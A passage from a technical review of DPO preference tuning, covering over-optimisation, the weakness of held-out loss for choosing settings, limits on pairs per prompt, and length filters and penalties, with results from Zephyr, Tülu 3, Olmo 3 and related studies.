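An older result seems to conflict with this. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. After one pass, the model ranked the preferred response above the rejected one in almost every training pair, which they described as strong overfitting. Yet their best model, trained for three passes, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades, while a model trained for one pass scored 7.00. Longer DPO training did lower the scores when the preceding SFT stage had run for more than one pass.

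This early and influential recipe showed that a model can fit its training labels perfectly and still improve. That remains true, but the measurements were narrow, because GPT-4 graded both chat benchmarks and had also produced the training labels. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its outputs. A model that kept moving towards GPT-4's preferences might therefore have lost other abilities without scoring lower on either benchmark.

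One of the Tülu 3 trial runs used the same learning rate, beta, batch size and number of passes (three) as the final Zephyr model. It started from a newer SFT checkpoint and scored 55.2 on a broader set of benchmarks, half a point below the score before DPO. The different starting model and benchmarks mean this is not a clean replication, but it gives little reason to treat three passes as a safe default.

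### Different tasks peak at different dataset sizes

*Olmo 3* varied the number of delta pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either did not help or lowered them. Scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, had not levelled off at the dataset size where the other two began to drop.

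The Olmo 3 models were trained for only one pass, so each extra pair was new and repetition cannot explain the decline. The decline looks like over-optimisation, and how much training it takes to appear depends on what is measured. With data like these, a filter that cut 200,000 pairs to 90,000 could raise the AlpacaEval score and lower the AIME score even if it chose the pairs at random. A filter study that reported only one of those benchmarks would be misleading.

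The team tuned dataset size along with the learning rate because the peaks differed. To compare types of prompt, they held the total at 100,000 pairs, with 50,000 from a base mixture and 50,000 from one domain. This separated the benefit of a domain from the effect of more training.

The peak of 75,000 to 100,000 pairs is specific to that experiment. The final preference mixture for the instruct model covers 259,922 prompts and combines delta pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. The Tülu 3 results also favoured much larger datasets. The pairs, models and learning rates all differed, so there is no single number of pairs beyond which DPO starts to do harm.

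### Over-optimisation within the first pass

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied these peaks more systematically. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches a target) and seven values of beta for each. Every run made one pass over the data, with four intermediate checkpoints, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

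The summaries' win rates first rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. Among the largest models, the runs with weak penalties for moving away did best after only about 25% of the data, then declined. With few checkpoints, the position of the peak is approximate, but it clearly came before the model had seen any pair twice. In such a run, keeping a random quarter of the pairs could easily be mistaken for successful filtering.

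The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses, and its win rate showed little or no decline with the largest model. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and distance, but win rate still rose and then fell as distance increased, so length was not the only shortcut involved.

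Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning with reward models:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. When $b$ is positive, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results support a peak but not this exact shape. The main experiments used one task and models that were small and weak even by 2024 standards. Further runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences showed similar trends.

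### Why held-out loss is a poor guide

The usual way to detect overfitting is to set some examples aside and track the loss on them. For DPO, this catches memorisation but can miss the other problems. Rafailov and colleagues found that, within any one model size, neither the loss nor the proportion of preference pairs ordered correctly was clearly related to the quality of a model's summaries. A falling probability for the chosen responses was not a reliable warning sign either, because win rates at first improved as that probability fell, and only later declined.

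Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested held-out loss as a way of choosing settings. They held out 1,300 pairs from the Olmo 3 instruct preference data and used the other 258,622 to train Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each size they tried 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and beta, then evaluated the trained models on four chat benchmarks and seven fixed tests of abilities such as mathematics and common sense.

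To summarise what a bad choice costs, they used normalised regret. Let $Z_i$ be the average score of setting $i$, after putting all the benchmarks on a common scale. Its regret is

$$\text{regret}_i=\frac{\max_j Z_j-Z_i}{\max_j Z_j-\min_j Z_j}$$

The best setting has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. If the best setting scores 1.0, the worst −1.5 and the chosen one −0.25, the regret is 1.25 divided by 2.5, or 0.5.

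Choosing the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave a mean regret, on a scale from 0 (best setting) to 1 (worst), of 0.50 on the fixed tests, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven together. A random choice would average 0.5 if the scores were evenly spread between best and worst. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. Rank correlations were 0.10 for the fixed tests, 0.18 for the chat benchmarks and 0.14 for all eleven, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

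One problem is that the DPO loss depends on beta as well as on the model. If the log-ratios of two responses differ by 20, the loss is 0.60 when beta is 0.01 and 0.37 when it is 0.04, even though the model behaves identically. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared learning rates within each value of beta. The correlation with overall benchmark performance was then −0.67 for the smallest model, 0.67 for the largest, and between 0.05 and 0.33 for the others. Accuracy on the training pairs, which doesn't depend on beta in this way, correlated strongly with benchmark performance for the two smallest models (0.95 and 1.00) but weakly or negatively for the other three (−0.23, −0.40 and 0.11).

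Held-out loss did somewhat better in an earlier search by the same group. That search covered values of beta up to 1 and started from different SFT checkpoints. Picking the run with the lowest loss gave a mean regret of 0.21 across all benchmarks, though still 0.39 for chat. The wider range may have included some very bad settings that the loss could rule out. These results suggest that held-out loss can expose a failed run but is unreliable for choosing between plausible ones.

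The study trained each setting with one random seed and varied learning rate and beta, not filters, so its results are only indirect evidence about filters. But a developer who judges filters by held-out loss faces the same gap between loss and quality, along with two further problems.

Applying the filter to the held-out pairs as well can lower the loss without improving the model. Suppose half the held-out pairs are near-ties on which judges split 60 to 40, and the other half are clear cases on which they split 90 to 10. A model that predicted these proportions exactly would have an average loss of 0.50. Removing the near-ties would cut its loss to 0.33. All the models in a comparison should therefore be evaluated on the same held-out pairs.

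Unfiltered held-out pairs create the opposite problem, because they keep the length bias of the original data. A length filter that weakened a model's preference for long answers could raise the held-out loss while making the answers better. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* scores its filters by held-out accuracy, which has the same limitation but does show whether a filter helps a model learn clean labels from noisy data.

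### Comparing filters on downstream performance

Downstream benchmarks avoid these problems but often rank settings differently. In the Qwen3 experiments, the chat benchmarks ranked the settings fairly consistently, with average correlations between pairs of benchmarks from 0.47 to 0.84, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for the fixed tests. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on the fixed tests with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and best at chat with one-fifth of that. The best amount of optimisation therefore depends on the task, as the best dataset size did in Olmo 3. Mahadik and colleagues point out that the fixed tests deliberately cover different abilities, so ranking the settings differently does not make them bad tests.

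The best settings also depend on the data, which complicates any comparison of filters at a single learning rate. When Lambert and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model on two datasets, the ranking of the datasets reversed with the learning rate. At $5\times10^{-7}$, a simple mixture of four sources scored 72.7 and their best mixture scored 71.1. At $2\times10^{-7}$, the simple mixture scored 71.2 and the best mixture scored 74.4.

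Mahadik and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they repeated nine of their settings on UltraFeedback. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the setting that had worked best on the Olmo 3 data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. The shorter run may partly explain the reversal, because one pass over UltraFeedback took about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 for the Olmo 3 data, and the best UltraFeedback settings all used the highest learning rate tested. A filter that removes three quarters of a dataset shortens training by a similar proportion.

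A fair comparison would therefore tune the learning rate and beta separately for each filtered dataset and its control. That multiplies the number of training runs, but short runs can narrow the choice of settings. On the Olmo 3 data, the ranking of settings after 600 updates, about 30% of a run, correlated with the final ranking at 0.76 to 0.90 for the four smaller models and 0.63 for the largest. Rankings taken much earlier may be unreliable. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for chat performance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 0.08 after 96 updates and 0.72 after 144.

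## Limiting the number of preferences per prompt

Evidence that many comparisons per prompt can cause overfitting dates back to InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, then trained a reward model on every pairwise comparison from each ranking. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data.

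A ranking of $K$ responses gives

$$\binom{K}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Each response appears in $K-1$ of them. In a shuffled dataset, those appearances mostly fall in different updates, so one pass can train the model on the same text up to eight times. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model tended to overfit after a single pass over the data, and they reasoned that repeating text within a pass does the same harm as adding passes.

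### One ranking, six pairs

In the invented record with responses A to D, ranked from best to worst, the six pairs use the responses as follows.

| Response | Times chosen | Times rejected | Net push on the first DPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The last column is for the case where all six pairs fall in the first update. Every pair then has the same weight, so the pushes on each response's log-probability add up. B and C are each chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so the pushes on them partly cancel.

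Keeping only the pair made of the best response, A, and the worst, D, gives A a push of +1 and D a push of −1, and leaves B and C at 0. Pairing A with each of the others gives A +3 and the others −1 each, so training pushes the second-best response, B, down as hard as the worst.

The six labels from a ranking of four responses also contain less information than six independent judgements. Six independent labels have 64 possible combinations, but only 24 are consistent with a ranking. Once a judge has put A over B, B over C and C over D, the other three labels follow.

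Mistakes also repeat across pairs. If the judge wrongly puts D first, all three pairs that contain D get the wrong label, so training on all six pairs pushes the model towards the same bad response three times. Drawing one of the six pairs at random would give a wrong label half the time, which is the same expected share of errors, but it would push the model towards D at most once.

### Why the reward-model result may not carry over

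Ouyang and colleagues stopped the overfitting by treating all of a prompt's comparisons as a single batch element. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss for one prompt is

$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_i)-r_\theta(x,y_j)\bigr)$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$. The fraction in front gives each prompt the same total weight. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Grouping also saves computation, because the model scores each response once and reuses the score in all its comparisons.

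They report much better accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons, but give no figures and don't test the parts of the change separately. Grouping put all comparisons that use a response into the same update, and the weighting made the prompts' influence more equal. If the number of elements per batch stayed the same, grouping also reduced the number of updates per pass through the data. Any of these changes could have reduced overfitting.

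One reason for caution in applying the result to DPO is that held-out accuracy directly measures how well a reward model predicts preferences, which is what a reward model is for, whereas held-out loss is a poor guide to whether a DPO model writes good answers. In InstructGPT's SFT stage, for example, loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the answers.

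The other reason is that the two kinds of model can fail differently. A model that DPO repeatedly trains to reject D can undergo likelihood displacement, which cannot happen in a reward model because it generates no text. Repetition could therefore do more or less harm in DPO than in a reward model, and only DPO experiments can show which.

### Four remedies compared

Developers can limit repetition by capping the number of pairs per prompt, keeping only one pair per prompt, weighting prompts equally, or placing all of a prompt's pairs in one batch. The table shows each remedy applied to an invented dataset of 10,000 prompts with four ranked responses each. Every run makes one pass over its data, with 120 pairs per batch.

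| Method | Pairs | Updates | Updates that use the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, shuffled | 60,000 | 500 | up to 3 |
| Cap of two pairs | 20,000 | 167 | up to 2 |
| One pair | 10,000 | 83 | 1 at most |
| All pairs, shuffled, prompts weighted equally | 60,000 | 500 | up to 3 |
| All pairs, grouped by prompt | 60,000 | 500 | 1 |

A cap on the number of pairs per prompt removes repetition by discarding comparisons, which also shortens training. The strictest cap keeps one pair, and its effect depends heavily on which pair the developer keeps.

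Equal weighting doesn't help in this example because every prompt has six pairs, so the weights just multiply the whole loss by one sixth. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. Weighting matters when prompts have different numbers of pairs, such as when a length filter leaves six pairs on one prompt and one on another. It then stops a few prompts from dominating, though the model still trains on the same text several times.

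Grouping keeps every comparison and uses each response in only one update per pass. It also reduces the number of log-ratios DPO computes per prompt from twelve (two for each of six pairs) to four. However, a batch of 120 grouped pairs covers only 20 prompts, while a shuffled batch covers nearly 120, so each update reflects a narrower range of tasks. Batches of 120 prompts would restore the variety but reduce the run to 83 updates, the same number as with one pair per prompt.

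### More pairs from the same prompts

The largest direct test with DPO comes from Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues took UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, each with four responses, and formed progressively more pairs from those responses, producing datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest dataset gave about the same average score as the smallest. As the number of pairs per prompt rose, scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval, DROP (a reading-comprehension test) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

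They do not report matching the number of updates. If they used a single pass and a fixed batch size, training on the largest dataset would have taken six times as many updates as training on the smallest. The result is good evidence that recombining the same responses is a poor use of computing time, but weaker evidence that repetition caused the declines, because longer training can lower scores even when every pair is new, as in the *Olmo 3* experiments.

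Ties may also have contributed. The largest dataset is about as large as the set of all possible pairs, including ties. If it did contain the ties, about 11% of its labels reflected no real preference.

Lambert and colleagues' results for different data mixtures list one combination twice, with average scores of 62.27 and 61.25. A gap of less than a point in these experiments is therefore weak evidence, whether the discrepancy comes from variation between runs, an unlisted difference in settings or a labelling error.

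*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report by the Ling Team at Ant Group, describes adding pairs by sampling new responses to the same prompts at different temperatures, rather than recombining existing responses. Temperature controls how random the output is. Performance was slightly worse than with the original dataset, and the team concluded that it is more useful to add diverse, unique prompts. The report gives no figures for this test and does not mention matching the number of training updates. Changing the temperature may also have changed the quality of the responses, so repeated prompts may not have caused the decline.

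Feng and Yang (2026) describe a much smaller experiment in enough detail to check the updates. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, they trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. The chosen response was always Shakespeare's own continuation, and the model generated the rejected ones. Feng and Yang measured quality with chrF, which scores the overlap in short character sequences between the output and the original.

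DPO scored 0.28 higher than SFT when trained with one rejected continuation for each of 65 prompts. With five for each of the same prompts (325 pairs), no checkpoint beat the SFT model. Feng and Yang explain that training reinforced a narrow set of prompts too strongly.

Both runs used a batch size of eight and the same maximum number of passes, so the larger dataset led to about five times as many updates. The 65-pair run was at its best after four passes, or about 36 updates, when the model had trained on each Shakespeare continuation four times. One pass over the 325 pairs takes about 41 updates and uses each continuation five times. These two checkpoints are roughly comparable, since the runs had made nearly the same number of updates and repeated the chosen text nearly as often, yet only the 65-pair run had improved on SFT.

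That leaves the rejected responses as a possible explanation. The 65-pair run used the candidate least similar to the original, while the 325-pair run also used more similar ones. DPO can work poorly when the two responses in a pair are very similar.

The gain could also be due to chance. When Feng and Yang evaluated one SFT checkpoint with 20 random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, the same size as the gain. The experiment also used only 12 development poems and a very small model, so it is weak evidence about a normal DPO run.

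### When extra pairs bring new responses

A prompt can supply several preference pairs without reusing any response. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. The researchers paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not, taking ten pairs per problem. They went through the two lists in parallel and returned to the start of a list only when it ran out. A problem with 15 solutions of each kind therefore gives ten pairs with no solution used twice, but a problem with only two incorrect solutions uses each of them five times.

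One round of training raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1%. Doubling the number of pairs per problem raised it to 74.8%. Training again on fresh pairs from the improved model raised it further, to 78.0% after the second round and 81.6% after the fourth.

Doubling the pairs did not reduce accuracy, but the gain of 1.7 points amounts to about 22 of the 1,319 test problems. Pang and colleagues limited each round to 5,000 updates and kept the best checkpoint, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be with one pass over each dataset. The two runs may still have used different numbers of updates, and neither used one pair per problem.

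The loss also differed from ordinary DPO by including an SFT term, which rewards a high probability for the chosen solution and so counteracts likelihood displacement. Without that term, training on the same first-round pairs gave only 61.8%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with 15 pairs per problem, ordinary DPO scored 12.4%, just below the starting model, while the modified loss scored 17.7%. Ordinary DPO may therefore benefit less from many pairs per prompt. The labels also came from checking final answers, which is usually more reliable than a judge's view of an open-ended reply.

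In *BPO*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024) come closest to comparing more prompts with more pairs per prompt at equal dataset size. They grouped the prompts of a safety dataset by topic and kept the most typical tenth. For each prompt they kept, they sampled new responses from an SFT model and used GPT-4's scores to build about nine pairs. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

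| Training data | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, one original pair each | 50,489 | 4.90 | 36.8% |
| Typical tenth of prompts, one original pair each | 5,094 | 5.12 | 45.8% |
| The same tenth, about nine new pairs each | 45,522 | 5.19 | 46.2% |
| Random tenth of the new pairs | 4,552 | 5.02 | 43.5% |
| Selected tenth of the new pairs | 4,570 | 5.45 | 48.2% |

The second row shows that almost all of the AlpacaEval gain between the first and third rows came from dropping nine tenths of the prompts, and little came from adding pairs to those that remained. On a second dataset, of helpfulness preferences, the new pairs contributed more, raising AlpacaEval from 20.1% to 25.3%. In both cases the source of the responses and the judge changed along with the number of pairs.

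The third and fourth rows share a source and a judge. Using all the new pairs beat using a random tenth of them on both benchmarks, as it did with a larger model and with the second dataset. This is some evidence against a strict cap, but the full set had ten times as many pairs and would normally involve far more updates. A random tenth would also leave roughly four in ten prompts with no pair, which a cap of one pair per prompt would not do.

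The last row shows the method Wang and colleagues propose. They measured how each pair would change the model, grouped the pairs by that effect, and kept those nearest the centre of each group. Most prompts ended up with one pair and a few with several. The resulting set beat a random selection of about the same size, which suggests that a flexible limit can work better than leaving the number to chance. However, the method also picks different pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of pairs per prompt.

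### Ordering or sampling the pairs

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, argue that the order in which a model trains on a prompt's preference pairs matters. Their method, Curri-DPO (also written Curry-DPO), pairs the best of four responses with each of the others. The model trains first on the best and worst responses, then on the best and third-best, and finally on the best and second-best. The latest version of the model becomes the reference model at the start of each stage.

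Curri-DPO beat ordinary DPO with one pair per prompt by up to 7.5 percentage points in win rate. Pattnaik and colleagues warn against simply pooling the pairs, and found that using all six brought very little further gain for the extra computation. The comparison with single-pair DPO changes the reference model as well as the number of pairs. Curri-DPO's three stages contain three times as many pairs as one pass with a single pair per prompt, and replacing the reference model between stages resets every margin to zero. This lets the model move further from the SFT model than it could in a single stage with the same beta.

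In an independent test, Wang and colleagues compared Curri-DPO with ordinary DPO on several pairs per prompt, using datasets of equal size, for two models and two sources of data. Curri-DPO did better in three of the four cases on MT-Bench but in only one on AlpacaEval. Ordering the pairs may help, but the benefit is not consistent.

The method is still used as a baseline. *STAGE* (2026) adapts it to delta pairs by taking the chosen response from a 235-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from models with 0.6, then 8, then 30 billion parameters. It uses the weaker model's size as a proxy for the score gap, so the curriculum doesn't require a judge.

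Hard preference sampling takes a different approach. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, generated 100 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model, but used only one rejected response per prompt at each step. If $s_i$ is the score of rejected response $i$, the probability of drawing it is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\gamma s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma s_j}}$$

where $\gamma$ controls the difficulty. During training, $\gamma$ rises from −5 to 5. For two responses whose scores differ by 1, the lower-scoring one is about 148 times as likely to appear at the start, and the higher-scoring one is about 148 times as likely at the end. Like Curri-DPO, the method moves from easy comparisons to hard ones.

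Zou and colleagues compared their loss with one that fits the full ranking of each prompt's responses. Under their assumptions, the error of the full-ranking loss is at most proportional to $n^2/\sqrt m$, where $n$ is the number of responses per prompt and $m$ is the number of prompts. The limit for their own loss is proportional to $n/\sqrt m$. If the number of responses per prompt doubles, keeping the limit unchanged takes 16 times as many prompts for the full-ranking loss and four times as many for theirs. In this analysis, extra responses are therefore no substitute for extra prompts, although these are upper limits and real errors may not grow with $n$.

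In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model made two passes over the prompts with each method.

| Method | Human rating (out of 5) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst response only | 3.82 | 62.8 |
| Full ranking | 3.69 | 168.4 |
| Hard preference sampling | 3.93 | 64.4 |

The ratings come from 20 people who judged answers to 30 prompts. The full ranking took 2.7 times as long as a single pair and did no better. Hard preference sampling did slightly better, but it is closer to a cap of one pair per prompt in each pass than to training on many pairs. It draws a new rejected response from a large pool on each pass, so two passes use at most two of the rejected responses to each prompt.

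Models trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences between model responses, with three pairs per prompt generally performed best after the first pass through the data. This fits the idea that repeated text causes earlier overfitting but does not establish it, because performance can also peak early for other reasons, such as too high a learning rate, as the Tülu 3 trial runs suggest.

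### Prompts the model saw during SFT

A prompt can also recur across stages of training. A per-prompt cap does not prevent this repetition, because each prompt might appear only once in the DPO data.

Lambert and colleagues found that unused prompts did slightly better than reused ones in their 100,000-prompt comparison. But when they added prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, reused prompts alone gave a better average than reused and unused prompts together.

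The mixture with only reused WildChat prompts scored 62.27, slightly higher than the 61.55 for the mixture with both reused and unused prompts. The first mixture appears twice in the results, and its other score, 61.25, would reverse the ranking. Adding the unused prompts also made the dataset larger, so the test did not compare reused and unused prompts at equal size. The developers left the 82,783 unused WildChat prompts out of the final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model but included them for the 70-billion-parameter model.

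In Feng and Yang's sonnet comparison, DPO on sonnets that the model had already seen in SFT gained 0.19 over the SFT model, while DPO on unseen sonnets gained 0.28. The difference is well within the random variation. Neither study gives a strong reason to exclude SFT prompts from preference data, particularly when those prompts cover tasks that the unused ones do not.

### Testing caps at equal updates

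None of these studies compares several caps at an equal number of updates. Researchers running such a test would have to choose what else to hold constant, and that choice can change a cap's effect.

Suppose a developer has only the 10,000 prompts from the earlier example. One pass over all six pairs per prompt takes 500 updates. With one pair per prompt, 500 updates take six passes. The model then trains on the best and worst responses six times each instead of three, and never uses the middle two. For the same number of updates, the cap therefore increases repetition. It can reduce repetition only if training is shorter or new prompts replace the discarded pairs.

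If more prompts are available, the developer can keep the total at 60,000 pairs and vary how they are spread.

| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Responses to generate and score |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 120,000 |
| 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 40,000 |

Here each prompt needs two responses for one pair, three for three pairs and four for six pairs. With one pass and the same batch size, all three runs make the same number of updates, so differences in model quality would show how well extra pairs substitute for extra prompts. The Tülu 3 results suggest that the 60,000-prompt dataset would do best, but it also needs the most responses. If the 10,000-prompt dataset did nearly as well, it would do so with a third as many responses to generate and score.

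## Filtering by response length

A per-prompt cap reduces repetition, but it does nothing about a feature that most of the chosen responses share. The most familiar example is length. In the invented record, the longer response wins all six pairs, so the label agrees with length whichever pair a cap keeps. A length filter is meant to weaken that link before training starts. Researchers can also change the loss to address the same problem without removing pairs, and they have tested this approach much more thoroughly than filtering.

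### Four length rules, and truncation

A maximum length filter drops any pair in which either response exceeds a fixed number of tokens. In the invented record, a maximum of 600 tokens removes every pair containing response A and leaves B–C, B–D and C–D. The filter doesn't limit the difference in length within a pair, so a 590-token answer could still be paired with a 20-token one. It also removes tasks that call for long answers.

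A limit on the length difference can be absolute or one-sided. An absolute limit drops a pair when either response is much longer than the other. A one-sided limit drops a pair only when the chosen response is much longer. It keeps pairs with a much longer rejected response, which teach the model that shorter is better. These pairs have high CHES scores, so keeping them could also worsen likelihood displacement.

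A limit on the length ratio allows a smaller difference in tokens between short responses than between long ones. With a maximum ratio of 1.5, the filter removes a pair with responses of 30 and 50 tokens but keeps one with responses of 1,000 and 1,500 tokens.

Balancing keeps pairs of any length but discards enough of them that the longer response wins about half of those that remain. This can remove much of the data. If the longer response wins 73% of the pairs, for example, balancing discards 46% of them. Balancing also requires some pairs that the shorter response won, and the invented record has none.

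(Some developers also use the length of the rejected response to judge the prompt, which is really a quality filter.)

Training software commonly cuts off text beyond a maximum sequence length, which changes response lengths even when nobody has chosen a length filter. With a limit of 200 tokens per response, A keeps only its first 200 tokens, and its difference from D falls from 540 tokens to 100. A filter that allows differences of up to 100 tokens would drop the pair A–D before truncation but keep it afterwards. However, the judge scored the whole of A, and the truncated version may lack the part that earned the 4.5. Truncation also removes the token that marks the end of the response, so the training data no longer shows where A stops.

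*Olmo 3* limits sequences in preference training to about 16,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter instruct model and about 8,000 for the 32-billion-parameter thinking model. Limits this high should rarely affect ordinary chat, but they could cut long reasoning short.

### How length alone lowers the loss

Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of every token in all four invented responses by 0.02. The model has learned nothing about which response is better. With a beta of 0.1, the losses are nevertheless:

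| Pair | Length difference (tokens) | DPO loss | Length-normalised DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 460 | 0.335 | 0.693 |
| A–C | 520 | 0.303 | 0.693 |
| A–D | 540 | 0.292 | 0.693 |
| B–C | 60 | 0.635 | 0.693 |
| B–D | 80 | 0.616 | 0.693 |
| C–D | 20 | 0.673 | 0.693 |

For A–D, the log-ratios are 12.8 and 2.0, so the margin is 1.08 and the loss is 0.292. For B–D, they are 3.6 and 2.0, so the margin is 0.16 and the loss is 0.616. The average loss over all six pairs is 0.476, below the starting value of 0.693. With length-normalised DPO, both responses in every pair get 0.02, so the loss stays at 0.693.

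The same calculation shows what a filter has to achieve. If $\Delta_i$ is the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in pair $i$, and every token's log-ratio is $\varepsilon$, the average loss over $N$ pairs is

$$L(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\varepsilon\Delta_i}\right)$$

At the start of training, where $\varepsilon$ is 0, the slope of this curve is $-\beta/2$ times the average of the $\Delta_i$, so the initial pull towards the shortcut depends on the average signed difference in length. In the invented record, that average is 280 tokens. A 100-token limit on the difference reduces it to 53, and a maximum ratio of 1.5 reduces it to 40, so both rules greatly weaken this pull without removing it.

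If the average length difference between chosen and rejected responses is exactly zero, a uniform shift in either direction can only raise the loss, because the loss is convex in the shift and flat at zero. Choosing the longer response in half the pairs doesn't guarantee a zero average. Suppose the chosen response is 300 tokens longer in half the pairs and 60 tokens shorter in the other half. Chosen responses are then still 120 tokens longer on average.

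In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) balanced response lengths in the preference data they used to train separate reward models. They grouped the pairs by length difference, then discarded pairs within each group until the preferred response was the longer one as often as the shorter one. They also found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning had brought over SFT models. They traced the length bias mainly to the reward models, which easily picked it up from preference data.

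A uniform shift is an idealisation, since one token's probability can rise only if another's falls. It also leaves out other ways a model can learn to favour long responses. The model can make headings, caveats and closing offers of help more likely, since long answers contain more of them, or it can learn to delay ending the response. These changes raise the average log-ratio per token in long responses, so length normalisation doesn't cancel them.

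### The Olmo 3 filter

The most informative case of a length filter in a full training recipe is *Olmo 3*. Before filtering, a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 had a chosen response at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For delta pairs, the corresponding figure was 564 tokens. The two ways of building pairs therefore produced almost the same bias. (The two models behind a delta pair also differ in style, which a length limit doesn't address.)

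The team did not specify whether their 100-token limit was absolute or one-sided. They applied it only to chat and multi-turn data, so it probably did not affect most of the dataset. WildChat and the two multi-turn sets supply 40,248 of the 259,922 prompts in the final mixture, about 15%, though other sources may also have counted as chat.

The team used the filter in addition to a length-normalised loss, which they applied in all their preference tuning. They had found that even with this loss, models often learned the length bias and wrote much longer answers after preference tuning. One would expect this if the models were also learning the habits that go with long answers.

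To choose the limit, the team built datasets with different cutoffs, kept the best checkpoint at each length budget, and then picked one by reading its answers and weighing performance against length. Neither the main text nor the appendices give scores for the individual cutoffs, so anyone who reuses the 100-token limit is relying on a judgement about one model and can't check how 50 or 200 tokens would have performed.

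The results of length control appear mostly in words:

- Answers became substantially shorter on average.
- Scores fell on benchmarks that favour long answers, particularly the maths tests AIME and MATH.
- In informal testing, the team almost always preferred the more concise model.
- Reinforcement learning that started from the concise model ended with better performance and progressed more steadily. Runs from a higher-scoring model without length control tended to show signs of instability or decline earlier.

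The fall in maths scores is relative to DPO without length control. DPO still raised the released 7-billion-parameter model's scores above its SFT results, from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH and from 6.7 to 23.5 on AIME 2024.

The team limited the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning, and conjectures that the later gain arose because a concise model could make better use of those tokens. Repeating the comparison between the concise and the wordier starting model under a larger limit would test this directly. The team tried limits of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and saw little effect on scores, but a concise model's responses might have been shorter than either limit.

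The two starting models may also have differed in more than the filter, because the team tuned the learning rate and dataset size too. When final checkpoints tied on average score, the team gave more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help. The result is decent evidence that a concise model was a better starting point for this reinforcement-learning stage. It is much weaker evidence that removing pairs by length reduces overfitting, because there was no size-matched control.

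### A length penalty in the loss

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, kept all the pairs and changed the objective. They subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The DPO derivation then goes through as before and gives

$$\ell_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\rho(y_c)-\beta\rho(y_r)+\alpha|y_c|-\alpha|y_r|\bigr)$$

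The $\alpha|y_c|$ term penalises length despite its plus sign. When the chosen response is longer, length already accounts for part of the preference in the loss, so the pair has less influence on the model. When the rejected response is longer, the length difference counts against the preference, so the pair has more influence.

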